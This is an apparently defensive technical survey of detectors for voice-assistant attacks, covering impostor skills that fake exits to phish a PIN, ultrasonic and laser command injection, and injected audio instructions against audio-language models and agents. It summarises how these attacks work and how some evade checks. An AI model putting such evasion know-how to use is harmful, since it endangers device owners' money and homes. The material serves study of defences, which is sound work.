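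Zhang's team chose the 0.8 threshold by scoring two sets of sentences. Legitimate replies from their own apps and 20 popular ones scored at most 0.79, while machine-generated paraphrases of the assistant's messages scored at least 0.83. The gap is narrow, and the team reported no separate error rates for the checker on new replies. An attacker could reword a fake announcement by hand until it scored below 0.8, or leave the announcement out.

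### Infer whether the user meant to leave

The other part, the user intention classifier, is designed to detect when the user's speech signals a context switch, meaning a request intended for the assistant or for another app. Wording alone is often not enough to identify one. For example, "Play thunderstorm sounds" is a normal request to a sleep-sound app, but it could also be a request to open another app called Thunderstorm Sounds.

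The classifier therefore compares the utterance with the assistant's known commands and with the running app. It computes the highest and average similarity to the known commands, and checks whether the utterance contains another app's name. For the running app, it computes the similarity to the app's last reply, the five highest similarities to sentences in the app's store description, and the average similarity over that description. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these ten numbers to classify the utterance.

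Most of the evidence about real users came from apps that the team published on the Alexa store. Four played sleep sounds and had names similar to a popular app's, and a fifth with an unrelated name served as a control. The team reports 2,699 users and 21,308 commands in a month. The apps did what they advertised and attacked nobody, but users often spoke to them as if they were Alexa, with requests such as "Switch off the TV" and "What's the weather in Northridge?"

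Two experts labelled whether the user was trying to switch context in each of 550 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so even people who can read the whole exchange disagree about some cases. Most of the utterances were ordinary requests to the app, so the team replaced some with commands for opening apps, taken from the app stores. The final set had 1,100 context switches and 1,100 other utterances.

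Precision was 96.48% and recall 95.16% in fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. Many of the context switches were stock phrases inserted into conversations where they had never occurred. These are probably easier to recognise than a real user's "I meant walk back to the timer".

### One dialogue through both parts

Suppose someone is using an app called Night Rain, which has just asked, "Which sound would you like?" The user says "open My Bank", naming another app. The table compares this with a request that Night Rain could properly handle. Night Rain and all the scores are invented.

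| What the classifier measures | "Open My Bank" | "Play thunderstorm sounds" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to an assistant command | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Average similarity to assistant commands | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Contains another app's name | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity to Night Rain's last reply | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Five highest similarities to its description | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| Average similarity to its description | 0.19 | 0.47 |
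| Likely verdict | Context switch | Request to Night Rain |

Both utterances contain the name of another app, so the verdict depends on how well each fits Night Rain. For "open My Bank", the assistant can either close Night Rain or remind the user that it is still running.

Suppose the classifier misses the request, and Night Rain replies, "Sure, here is My Bank. What is your PIN?" The checker calculates a similarity of 0.87 between this reply and the assistant's usual announcement, and marks the reply as suspicious. When the user starts to answer, the assistant warns them before passing on the PIN. But if Night Rain says only "What is your PIN?", the similarity might be 0.35, and the checker would not mark the reply.

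### What the 95% figure measures

The team also ran the classifier on conversations from their published apps. It flagged 341 utterances as context switches, and a manual check confirmed 326 of them, a precision of 95.60%. This figure describes how well the classifier recognises users who are talking to the wrong listener. The apps were harmless, so none of the 341 alarms came from an attack, and the classifier's precision as an attack detector was zero in this test.

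Recall on this traffic is unknown because nobody labelled the utterances that the classifier passed. Among 9,582 requests, the team counted 52 to open another app and 485 to quit. Neither count gives the total number of context switches needed to calculate recall, because the confirmed switches also include questions about the time or the news.

The classifier produced far fewer false alarms on real traffic than the cross-validation result implies. A precision of 96.48% and a recall of 95.16% on balanced classes imply about 38 false alarms per 1,100 ordinary utterances, or 3.5%. At that rate, the roughly 9,200 ordinary requests in the real traffic would have produced about 320 false alarms, but the classifier produced 15. Requests to a sleep-sound app may be repetitive and easy to classify. The test may also have been too favourable, since the team drew some of the assistant commands on their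 list from the same collection of conversations. In the 2019 paper, 9,582 is both the number of utterances in this test and the total number of requests collected, so it is unclear how many of the labelled training examples the team left out of the test.

The team tested the detector against attacks only once, using 25 they wrote themselves. They logged conversations with ten popular apps, then inserted an attempt to switch apps in 15 cases and replaced the final reply with silence or an imitation of the assistant in the other ten. The detector caught all 25, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be around 11%. The attacks also included no replies designed to evade the similarity check.

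The reported delay of 0.003 milliseconds is also questionable because it probably leaves out the time needed to turn sentences into vectors.

### The 2018 and 2019 versions

Both versions report the same detection figures but describe the checker differently. The 2018 version describes a "blacklist" that lists silent replies. The 2019 paper describes templates of the assistant's utterances and does not list silence among them, although its staged attacks include empty replies. The 2019 slides by Zhang and colleagues still show a "black list" with an entry for empty responses. A builder should include silence, since it is one of the two main ways to fake an exit.

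The 2018 version calls a robust, complete intention classifier "beyond the scope of this paper" and presents its own as a sign that the approach is promising. The 2019 version calls its classifier a preliminary solution and adds that the data may not cover all real attacks and that attackers could learn to evade the published method. Yet its introduction claims over 95% precision "in defeating an ongoing VMA [voice masquerading attack] attack", although the experiment that produced this number included no such attack.

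Later summaries make the figure more misleading. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, say that the detector reduces the threat of masquerading "95% accurately". Their table of defences for speech recognition lists this 95% in the same "success" column as 99% for a detector of ultrasonic commands. The table names a different attack for each, but readers may still compare the two figures because they share a column. That comparison makes no sense, because the 95% concerns what users meant by their words and the 99% concerns where a sound came from. A device exposed to both attacks needs both kinds of detector.

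### SkillFence looks at the user's other activity

Context can also help before a conversation starts. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tried to stop Alexa from opening an impostor with a similar-sounding name, such as Phitbit instead of Fitbit. Its browser extension assumes that someone who regularly visits Fitbit's website, or has its Android app, means Fitbit.

An impostor can copy the name and web addresses in a store listing, so the system checks which Alexa app belongs to Fitbit by looking for a link to the Alexa listing on Fitbit's own website, which an impostor could not normally add. The extension then matches the user's browsing history and installed apps to verified Alexa apps, enables those apps, and disables others whose names sound similar. The matching happens on the user's computer, and the history stays there.

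Hooda's team tested this with data from 116 Alexa users. The system wrongly disabled 9.17% of the apps that people used. It failed to disable 19.83% of potential impostors, which the team defined as unused apps with names close to a used app's. When the team spoke the names of the apps each person used, the average share of requests that opened the wrong app fell from 6.2% to 1.8%.

These rates may be better than an automatic version would achieve. The team found the necessary links for only 474 of 3,659 Alexa apps that connect to a user's account. Of the 162 apps in the participants' data, 72 were missing from the system's table, so the team checked and added them by hand.

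An attacker who knows the system could try to plant visits in the browsing history. SkillFence counts a website only after several sessions with at least three pages each, and ignores visits that come directly after a visit to an app's store page. The team argued that these rules would stop the attack but did not test this claim.

SkillFence does not check who or what spoke. Hooda and colleagues state that they did not design it for commands injected by ultrasound, lasers or perturbations. A hidden "open Fitbit" command would open the genuine Fitbit skill, as the system is designed to do.

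### What context can add against injected commands

Zhang's classifier might flag some injected commands by accident. If a hidden voice said "unlock the front door" while Night Rain was running, the words would look like a context switch. But the classifier would raise the same alarm if the user asked about the weather. If the user had opened the real My Bank and asked for a balance, a hidden "send two hundred dollars to Sam" would fit the conversation.

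Work on ordinary background speech gives some idea of how much the previous request can help. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024), Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues tried to make an assistant accept follow-up requests without a wake word while ignoring talk between people. They recorded 1,300 people solving tasks such as crosswords with an assistant's help, which gave about 245,000 pairs of utterances. The first utterance in each pair was always addressed to the assistant, and the second was in roughly one in five pairs.

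A language model with an added classifier used the recogniser's eight best guesses at the second utterance to identify genuine follow-ups. When set to reject 10% of them, it wrongly accepted 8.3% of other speech. Adding the user's previous request to its input reduced this to 4.8%. In a model that had only written instructions and no training for the task, adding the previous request raised false acceptances from 46.7% to 74.7%.

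None of that speech was hostile, so the result may not carry over to attacks. People talking to each other seldom sound as if they are giving a device an order, but an attacker's command is one. The team's instructions to the model even describe commands as typical of speech meant for an assistant.

Context can also mislead a system about harmless speech. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) reports that its most common false trigger is television dialogue in which a character asks a question. A stricter threshold reduced the rate to 3.4% but lowered recall by six percentage points. If the system keeps one person's context for too long, it can reject a genuine request from the next person who speaks.

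Implausible commands are easier to define for a smart home than for open conversation. *Make Your Home Safe* (2024) looks for odd sequences in a log of device actions, such as cooling switched on in winter or a water valve left open for three hours. This could expose some harmful actions whatever caused them, but sometimes only after a delay, because a valve has to stay open for a while before it looks odd. It would also miss an attacker who gives an ordinary command at a normal time, since nothing in the log would look unusual.

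Audio-language models could in principle check whether an instruction fits the conversation, but the self-reflection test caught only 28% of hidden instructions. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) uses a defensive prompt that tells the model to follow whichever competing instruction seems "most coherent and contextually relevant". An attacker can exploit this rule by wording a command to seem relevant. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, the injected commands begin with phrases such as "Task updated, execute now", which make an interruption look like the next step of the user's task.

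Another approach checks the action instead of the words. *AgentVisor* (2026), a general defence for language-model agents, checks before each tool call runs whether policy allows the tool, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match that request. Like the attention measure, it depends on telling the user's request apart from the suspect audio. If an injected command enters the transcript as the user's own request, the resulting tool call will match it.

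The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* therefore first tries to split the incoming sound into two tracks, one for each voice. It then compares the speakers and transcribes the quieter track. It blocks the input if that track is loud enough, comes from a different voice, and contains more than laughter or filler. The defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks on 11 models from 49.4% to 13.9%. For the ultrasonic attack, the rate fell from 81.6% to 34.0%. Most of this protection comes from analysing the sound, because the text filter checks only whether the second voice said something meaningful and does not compare it with the conversation.

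That means other people's conversations can cause the defence to block harmless requests. It blocked at most 1.5% of them when the background noise had been recorded in a station, in traffic, on a bus or in a park. The rate rose to 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. The team acknowledges that asking the user to confirm blocked requests has a drawback. At the meeting-room rate, someone who gave 20 harmless commands would have to confirm about seven of them.

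The team did not measure how well confirmation works. People who face frequent prompts may start approving them without thinking, and an attacker who can inject a command may also be able to inject "yes". For payments or door locks, a button on the user's phone would be safer than a spoken answer, because the attacker would then need more than access to the microphone.

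## Measure how sound decays across a device's microphones

An ultrasonic command can fit the conversation perfectly and leave almost ordinary speech in the recording, but it reaches the device as ultrasound, which spreads around a solid object much less evenly than a voice does. EarArray, a detector that Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented in 2021, compares the level of a command at several microphones on the same device and treats large differences as a sign of attack. It needs no ultrasonic sensor, because the differences remain in the recovered speech after the device filters out the ultrasound.

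Most of the difference in ultrasound levels between the microphones comes from the device itself, which blocks ultrasound from reaching its far side. The team describes the method as measuring how fast sound attenuates, or decays, on its way to the microphones, which is a little misleading. Air does absorb ultrasound faster than speech, but the loss across the width of a smart speaker is tiny.

### Three causes of attenuation

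The first cause is spreading. Sound from a small source covers a larger area as it travels, so its intensity $I$ falls with the square of the distance $d$:

$$I \propto \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

A microphone at distance $d_2$ from a source receives sound $20\log_{10}(d_2/d_1)$ dB quieter than one at distance $d_1$. If the source is 30 cm from the centre of a smart speaker 10 cm wide, the near side is 25 cm from the source and the far side 35 cm, so the difference is 2.9 dB. With the source 180 cm away, it is only 0.5 dB. The formula does not include frequency, so spreading in air weakens speech and ultrasound equally.

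Air also absorbs sound by turning some of its energy into heat. If $E(d)$ is the amplitude at distance $d$, the amplitude after a further distance $\Delta d$ is

$$E(d+\Delta d) = E(d)\,e^{-a(\omega)\Delta d}, \qquad a(\omega) = a_0\,\omega^n,$$

where $\omega$ is the angular frequency, $a_0$ is a constant and $n$ lies between 0 and 2. According to Penn State's *Absorption and Attenuation of Sound in Air*, the part of the loss due to friction and heat conduction grows with the square of the frequency. Oxygen and nitrogen molecules take up more energy as the sound makes them vibrate and rotate.

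*Continued Investigation into the Anomalous Behavior of Sound Absorption by Molecular Relaxation* (Evans, 1972) tabulates total sound absorption in still air at 20 °C. At 50% humidity, air absorbs 631 dB per kilometre at 25 kHz and 2.11 dB per kilometre at 500 Hz. The 50-fold rise in frequency increases absorption about 300-fold, far less than the 2,500-fold predicted by the square law that Zhang's team cites in its introduction. Over 10 cm, the losses are 0.063 dB and 0.0002 dB. At 30% humidity, the 25 kHz loss rises only to 0.072 dB. Two microphones of the same model can easily differ in sensitivity by more than that.

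The third cause is shadowing. Sound bends around an object, an effect called diffraction, if its wavelength is similar to the object's size or larger. Shorter waves bend less and leave a quieter region behind the object. Zhang and colleagues approximate the resulting loss as proportional to frequency:

$$L_{dif} \propto f.$$

The wavelength is the speed of sound, 343 metres a second, divided by the frequency, so it is 1.4 cm at 25 kHz and 69 cm at 500 Hz. A speaker 10 cm wide is therefore about seven wavelengths wide at 25 kHz, but only about a seventh of a wavelength wide at 500 Hz.

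An experiment by NASA researchers gives a rough idea of how large an object must be, relative to the wavelength, to affect sound noticeably. Maciulaitis, Seiner and Norum (1976), in *Sound Scattering by Rigid Oblate Spheroids, with Implication to Pressure Gradient Microphones*, put small microphones inside a flattened aluminium ball 25 cm across and played tones to it in an echo-free room. Their measurements agreed closely with theory. The object's effect on the sound was insignificant when its circumference was less than about 0.7 wavelengths, though the exact limit depended on its shape.

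For a round speaker 10 cm wide, the circumference is 0.46 wavelengths at 500 Hz and 23 at 25 kHz. The speaker is a cylinder rather than a flattened ball, but the difference in shape hardly matters at 23 wavelengths, which is far above the limit. The same rule puts the limit for this speaker at about 760 Hz. EarArray analyses sound up to 2 kHz, where the circumference is 1.8 wavelengths, so the upper part of an ordinary voice should already reach the microphones somewhat unevenly.

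### The microphone doubles the differences

Demodulation, the step in which the microphone turns ultrasound back into speech, enlarges the differences further. Let $h_i$ be the fraction of the original amplitude that reaches microphone $i$. Ordinary speech produces a recording whose amplitude is proportional to $h_i$. An ultrasonic command arrives as $h_i(1+m(t))\cos(\omega t)$, where $m(t)$ is the voice signal, and the squared term in the microphone's response turns this into speech of the form

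$$B\,h_i^2\,m(t).$$

The level difference between two microphones is then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{h_1^2}{h_2^2} = 2 \times 20\log_{10}\frac{h_1}{h_2},$$

which is twice the difference in the air. If ultrasound is 10 dB weaker at the back of a device than at the front, the recovered command is 20 dB weaker there.

Zhang and colleagues' equation for the recovered command contains $h$ rather than $h^2$, so their model omits this doubling. Their measurements still include it because they recorded the signal after the microphone had demodulated it.

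The table combines the three causes for a speaker 10 cm wide.

| Cause of the difference between near and far side | Speech at 500 Hz | Ultrasound at 25 kHz, in the air | The same after demodulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading, source 30 cm away | 2.9 dB | 2.9 dB | 5.8 dB |
| Spreading, source 180 cm away | 0.5 dB | 0.5 dB | 1.0 dB |
| Absorption over 10 cm | 0.0002 dB | 0.063 dB | 0.13 dB |
| Shadowing | Slight | Strong | Twice as many decibels |

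The doubling is exact only if both microphones have the same coefficient $B$ and neither overloads. Background noise also interferes, because the measured level at the far microphone stops falling once the command is quieter than the noise. Calibrating the microphones with audible sound corrects for differences in their normal sensitivity but not in $B$.

### Simulated and measured unevenness

Zhang's team first simulated the sound around a solid cylinder 10 cm wide and 16 cm high, with a flat source 30 to 180 cm away. At 25 kHz, the sound was concentrated on the side facing the source. Some of it bent around to the left and right, but almost none reached the back. At 500 Hz, the level was nearly uniform around the cylinder. Both patterns held at every distance.

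The team then built a cylinder of almost the same size, with one microphone in the centre of the top and four around the side, just below the upper edge. They played a 500 Hz tone from a small Bluetooth speaker. They also put the same tone on a 25 kHz carrier and played it through an array of 40 ultrasonic transducers. At each distance, they moved the source around the cylinder in steps of 30 degrees and calculated the variance of the power at the five microphones.

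| Distance of the source | Variance for the audible tone | Variance for the ultrasonic tone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.17–0.50 | 0.65–1 |
| Farther away, up to 180 cm | 0.15–0.62 | 0.57–1 |

The paper gives no unit for these values. At 30 cm, a threshold of 0.6 would separate the two kinds of sound completely. At longer distances the ranges overlap slightly, so a variance between 0.57 and 0.62 could come from either kind. The overlapping values may come from different distances or directions, but a detector has no information about the source's location, so it can't adjust its threshold to match.

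These measurements suggest that the main cause is shadowing, perhaps helped by the narrow beam of the transducer array, which the team also mentions. Moving the source from 30 to 180 cm cuts the difference due to spreading to about a sixth, yet the ultrasonic variance hardly changed. Absorption is too small at any distance to explain the variance. In a short abstract of the work, Zhang and Ji attribute the differences mainly to obstacles, meaning the surfaces of the device.

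The audible variance is harder to explain. Theory predicts that a 500 Hz tone from 180 cm away will be almost uniform across the microphones, but the measured variance reached 0.62 at the longer distances. Echoes in the ordinary office where the team worked could have contributed, because they make a steady tone louder in some spots than in others. One microphone was also less sensitive than the rest, which could have added to the variance.

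Anything else that makes the levels uneven could therefore cause a false alarm. If someone holds a phone with one microphone 3 cm from their mouth and another 15 cm away, spreading alone makes the voice 14 dB weaker at the second. The team placed its audible sources at least 30 cm from the device, so its results do not cover this case.

### From several recordings to a verdict

EarArray processes the recordings from all the microphones together.

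1. Filter each recording to keep only 50 Hz to 2 kHz, which the team treats as the typical range of a voice.
2. Remove the silent stretches.
3. Divide the remaining speech into windows of 0.4 seconds, each overlapping the next by 0.13 seconds.
4. Measure the power in the voice band at each microphone.
5. Calculate three features that describe how much the microphones differ.
6. Pass the features to a classifier.

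To find silence, the program cuts the recording into 0.4-second segments and measures the power $p$ of each. It uses Welch's method, which averages the spectra of short overlapping pieces to reduce noise. It discards segments whose power is at or below

$$0.04\,\max(p) + 3\,\min(p).$$

If the loudest segment has a power of 100 and the quietest a power of 1, the threshold is $4 + 3 = 7$. The program applies the threshold to the microphone with the strongest signal and removes the same stretches from the others.

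This rule works only if the recording contains some silence. If the quietest segment has a power of 40, the threshold is 124, which is higher than the power of the loudest segment, so the program discards everything. The same happens whenever the quietest segment has at least 32% of the power of the loudest. A builder should include a short pause before or after the command, and should not treat an empty result as benign.

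The first two features are the range of the band powers (the highest minus the lowest) and their standard deviation. The table shows invented values for five microphones, scaled so that the highest power is 1.

| Microphone | Voice | Ultrasonic command |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the source | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Behind | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| **Range** | **0.25** | **0.98** |
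| **Standard deviation** | **0.09** | **0.35** |

Dividing by the strongest power keeps a loud voice from producing a larger range than a quiet one at the same position. The paper does not describe this scaling step, so a builder has to add it.

The third feature is the Pearson correlation between the spectra of the two microphones that differ most in energy. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are their powers at frequency $k$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages, it is

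$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2\,\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The correlation between two spectra equals 1 when they have the same shape, even if one is much weaker. The team compared spectra instead of waveforms because sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, which would lower the correlation between waveforms. The correlation probably helps because a microphone in the shadow records little of an ultrasonic command, so background noise makes up more of its spectrum. It also adds new information, unlike the standard deviation, which is just the square root of the variance.

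The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which learns the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups of training examples. Zhang's team trained it on audible and ultrasonic commands recorded with their own microphone array. None of the features uses the distance to the source or between the microphones, so EarArray never calculates an actual decay rate. The boundary suits one arrangement of microphones on one shape of device, and a builder would need new recordings for a different arrangement or shape.

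### The 99% accuracy

The main tests used five commands, such as "Turn on airplane mode", in a synthetic voice and in the voices of 25 volunteers. The team played the audible versions through the Bluetooth speaker and the ultrasonic ones through transducer arrays at 25, 32 and 40 kHz, from many directions around and above the cylinder. The abstract reports 99% accuracy, but elsewhere the paper describes this result as both "above 99%" and "up to 99%".

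Accuracy was highest, 99.14%, at 40 kHz. This fits the shadowing explanation, because the wavelength at that frequency is only 0.86 cm. The wording of the command made little difference. For each of the five commands, the detector correctly classified 98.4% to 100% of the ultrasonic versions and of the audible ones.

The AUC figures are less consistent. For 0.4-second windows, the text gives an AUC of 100%, but the graph's label gives 0.99. If the graph is right, the detector rated some audible commands as more likely to be attacks than some actual attacks. For 0.6-second windows, both give 0.96.

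A separate test varied the window from 0.05 to 2.25 seconds. Performance improved up to 0.4 seconds, and with longer windows the detector correctly classified more than 99% of attacks and more than 99% of audible commands. This test must have used different recordings or settings from the one that produced the AUC of 0.96, because catching over 99% of attacks with under 1% false alarms implies an AUC of at least 0.98. The paper does not explain the difference. A 0.4-second window is a reasonable starting point, but a builder should test other lengths on the actual device.

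The test material was also less varied than its size suggests. The volunteers produced 500 recordings, which equals 25 people times five commands times four phones. If all four phones recorded each utterance, there were only 125 utterances. The team then played the recordings through the Bluetooth speaker, so these tests included no live voice. Audible and ultrasonic commands always came from different kinds of loudspeaker, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the loudspeakers as well as between the sounds.

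The paper does not describe how the team divided the recordings between training and testing. If overlapping windows from one recording ended up in both, the test was easier than it should have been.

A device must also combine the results from several windows into one decision. A two-second command contains about six windows at the overlap given above. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and the device rejected the command after any alarm, it would reject about 6% of genuine commands. Requiring alarms in most windows would avoid this, but could miss attacks that are detectable only in part of the command. Accuracy also depends on distance, noise, nearby walls, the placement of the attacker's loudspeakers and the device itself.

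### Finding the attacker's direction

After an alarm, EarArray estimates where the command came from by selecting the microphone with the strongest signal, and reports one of four directions. Someone at home could then check whether there is a window or a wall on that side. Smart speakers usually locate a talker by comparing when the voice reaches each microphone, but Zhang and colleagues found this unsuitable for ultrasonic commands because the signal at the shadowed microphones is too weak.

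The team tested this from 60 cm, with the source at 30-degree steps around the cylinder and three repetitions at each position. Accuracy was 100% in three of the four quarters and 97.89% in the other, so the 97.89% in the abstract is the worst result, although the authors also describe the accuracy as being "as high as 97.89%". The unweighted average over the four quarters is 99.47%.

According to the paper, one microphone responded more weakly than the others, which can affect which signal is chosen as the strongest. This contradicts the introduction's claim that microphone hardware does not affect the method. Comparing levels only works if the microphones are well matched or the program corrects for their differences.

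### Comparing microphones to detect lasers

A laser command can produce an even larger difference between microphones, because a narrow beam reaches only one of them. If the strongest power is 1 and the other four are close to 0, the range is about 1 and the standard deviation about 0.4, both larger than in the invented ultrasonic example above. Zhang's team argued that EarArray could therefore detect lasers too, but did not test this in the 2021 paper.

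A simple threshold might be enough against a single laser beam. Yang (2020), in *Protecting Voice-Activated Devices from Laser or Electromagnetic*, proposes recording how loud commands normally are at each microphone and setting a safe range for the ratio between these levels. A laser, or a radio signal that interferes with the electronics, could produce a difference of 20 dB or more, which means at least 100 times as much power at one microphone as at another.

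Spreading alone is unlikely to produce such a difference in normal use. If two microphones are 10 cm apart and in line with the source, the source would have to be about 1.1 cm from the nearer one to produce it. A finger or dirt over one of the microphone openings could still cause a false alarm, so the device should also check whether the same microphone recorded a weak signal during earlier commands.

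An attacker can defeat the threshold by lighting several microphones, as Sugawara and colleagues did with a widened beam. One wide beam from above can reach all the microphones if they are all on top, as they were on the smart speakers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. Microphones on opposite sides are harder to light together because light does not bend around the device.

An attacker could get around that difficulty with several beams. *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* presents a system that uses a single controller to operate several laser points, targeting every opening in an array at once. Earlier approaches needed more equipment for each additional microphone. To pass a check like EarArray's, the attacker would also have to make the recorded levels similar, since very different levels would still look suspicious. Even so, builders can't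 count on a laser leaving the other microphones silent.

### Hostile audio that travels like a voice

EarArray cannot detect a perturbation that an attacker plays as ordinary audible sound. The perturbation and the speech or music around it come from the same loudspeaker and bend around the device as a voice would at those frequencies. The microphones pick up both through their normal response, not the squared term, so the level differences do not double. All three features should fall in the benign range even if the recogniser outputs the attacker's chosen phrase.

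EarArray's benign training examples were commands played from a Bluetooth speaker, so its classifier learned to accept audible sound from a loudspeaker. It should therefore also accept an obfuscated command or a recording of the owner's voice. A perturbation in an uploaded file never passes through the device's microphones, so EarArray has no signals to compare.

Transcript comparisons have the opposite weakness, so a device exposed to both attacks could run both checks and act on an alarm from either. Many devices combine their microphone signals into a single channel before transcription, which removes the level differences, so the microphone check has to run before that step.

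## Look for other physical traces of an injected command

A device with one microphone can't compare sound levels between microphones, so its detector must find traces of the injection within a single recording or use another sensor. *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) presents LipRead, which checks a single recording for the squared copy of an ultrasonic command that the microphone's distortion leaves there.

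### Why the squared copy follows the speech

The pitched parts of speech consist of a fundamental frequency, above 50 Hz, and harmonics at multiples of it. If one of these has frequency $f$ and a slowly changing strength $a(t)$, its square is

$$a^2(t)\cos^2(2\pi f t) = \tfrac12 a^2(t) + \tfrac12 a^2(t)\cos(4\pi f t).$$

The last term lies at twice the original frequency, where the rest of the speech covers it. The term $\tfrac12 a^2(t)$ does not contain $f$, so it lies near 0 Hz whatever the speaker's pitch, and it rises and falls with the strength of the voice. Every harmonic adds a similar term near 0 Hz. Roy and colleagues put the width of each harmonic at about 20 Hz, so these terms lie below 20 Hz.

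A live voice has almost no energy there. But fans, air conditioners and wind do, and when the team tried using low-frequency energy alone, these sounds caused false alarms. LipRead therefore combines three features:

- **Power below 50 Hz.** This grows with the loudness of an attack but stays nearly flat for ordinary speech.
- **Correlation with the voice.** The program tracks the power around the fundamental frequency and the power below 20 Hz, drops the moments when the fundamental is weaker than average, and correlates the two.
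- **Amplitude skew.** A square is never negative, so it pushes the waveform upwards. The program divides the size of the highest peaks by that of the lowest troughs, averaging over the top 10% to limit the effect of outliers.

Suppose the fundamental's power at five moments is 4, 6, 9, 7 and 5. If the power below 20 Hz at those moments is 1.1, 1.4, 2.1, 1.6 and 1.2, the correlation between the two is 0.99, which suggests an attack. If the power below 20 Hz is instead 1.3, 1.5, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.4, the correlation is −0.16, which suggests background noise.

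The skew is easiest to see with a pure tone $v$ that swings between −1 and 1. In an attack, the microphone records it as $v + \tfrac12 v^2$, up to a scale factor, which swings between −0.5 and 1.5. Removing the constant part leaves a swing between −0.75 and 1.25, so the ratio of the positive peak to the negative peak, in magnitude, is about 1.7 instead of 1.

LipRead flags a recording based on whether its three values fall inside or outside an ellipsoid. Roy's team chose the ellipsoid to balance missed attacks against false alarms, and used the same one for every device and user.

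### LipRead's results

The team recorded five hours of spoken commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones, using Samsung S6 phones and separate microphone chips. The paper's introduction reports 97% precision and 98% recall against all attacks, while its section on undisguised attacks gives an average of 99% for both.

If attacks and speech make up the same shares of the clips as of the hours, the false positive rate is about 4% using the lower figures and about 1.4% using the higher ones. Someone who gives 30 commands a day would get roughly one false alarm a day at 4%, or one every two or three days at 1.4%.

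The detector also worked well in household noise. The team played 130 sounds at 50 to 80 dB with the voice held at 65 dB. Recall stayed close to 100%, and precision fell slightly only when the noise was extremely loud.

A builder has to check that the low frequencies reach the detector. Many audio systems filter out rumble, which would remove the evidence for two of the three features. EarArray discards everything below 50 Hz, so a device running both EarArray and LipRead needs to give LipRead the unfiltered signal.

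### How much an attacker can hide

Roy and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about LipRead and would try to remove these traces, which the EarArray paper warns is possible. They argue that adding low-frequency noise can hide the correlation but also raises the power below 50 Hz, which is suspicious in itself. Cancelling the squared copy with an opposite sound would avoid this, but the two would have to match exactly at the microphone. Low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel differently through a room, and the team assumed that the attacker could not measure those paths precisely.

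They made 4,000 attempts to hide the traces, counting only signals that the voice assistant still obeyed, and compared them with 450 words of ordinary speech. Correlation and low-frequency power separated most of the attacks from the speech, but some were too close to speech to tell apart, so the team added the skew. Performance hardly changed in further tests with four kinds of added noise.

This is better evidence than most detectors in this field have, but 3,500 of the attempts used random noise and only 500 used deliberately designed distortions. The paper also doesn't describe a program that repeatedly adjusted the signal to lower all three features. Temporal dependency detection also looked robust until someone wrote a better attack. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and that an attack may get through.

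The team had also tried comparing levels between microphones, the approach EarArray later took. This separated attacks from speech well on microphones about 7.3 cm apart, as in the Amazon Echo and Google Home. But two roughly synchronised ultrasound beams from opposite sides evened out the levels enough to resemble a normal voice. EarArray uses different features, so the result may not apply to it exactly, but anyone building it should test attacks from two sides.

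Another abandoned idea was to check whether the sound came from several loudspeakers. Long-range attacks need more than one, because a single powerful ultrasonic loudspeaker distorts its own signal and becomes audible. The method worked when the loudspeakers were more than 2 cm apart, but it could not detect a short-range attack that used only one loudspeaker.

### The DolphinAttack classifier and differences between microphones

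Zhang and colleagues had proposed a simpler detector in *DolphinAttack*. They noticed that a command recovered from ultrasound differed from an ordinary recording between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They computed 15 features from each recording and gave them to a support vector machine, the same kind of classifier EarArray uses.

The experiment used "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices, each recorded once as audible sound and once as ultrasound. Ten of the 24 recordings trained the classifier and the other 14 tested it. It classified all 14 correctly, but only seven of those were attacks, so the true miss rate could still be around 35%. The results show that the two kinds of recording can differ, but give little evidence of how well the detector would work on another phrase, a live voice or a different phone.

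Devices respond to ultrasound very differently. The *DolphinAttack* experiments succeeded on an iPhone 4s with carriers anywhere from 20 to 42 kHz, but on an iPhone 5s only at a few frequencies. On a Nexus 7 tablet, a 400 Hz tone carried on ultrasound below 23 kHz produced false tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz that were stronger than the original, but at higher carrier frequencies the original was stronger. A classifier trained on one combination of device and carrier may therefore learn distortions that another combination doesn't produce.

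This problem affects LipRead less because any microphone that recovers the command by squaring also produces the squared copy. But the strength of the copy and how well the microphone records below 50 Hz still vary between devices, so the ellipsoid that suited a Samsung S6 needs to be checked on other hardware.

### Learn what normal speech looks like

A detector trained only on ordinary audio can be built without collecting attacks for every device. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) built one, NormDetect, in *Learning Normality is Enough*. It relies on their finding that attacks look different from one device to another, whereas ordinary recordings share similar patterns in how their frequencies change over time.

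NormDetect compresses a recording's spectrum into a short numerical description and finds similar descriptions in a stored set learned from benign audio. It then rebuilds the spectrum from those stored descriptions and measures the error. Ordinary speech should come out nearly unchanged, while an attack contains patterns that the stored set doesn't match well. NormDetect replaces the recording's own description because a network that rebuilt the spectrum directly might learn to copy the distortion too.

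The team tested it on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. The average AUC was 0.9948. At the threshold where the miss rate equals the false positive rate, both were 2.23% (the equal error rate). Someone who gives 30 commands a day would get about 20 false alarms a month at that threshold.

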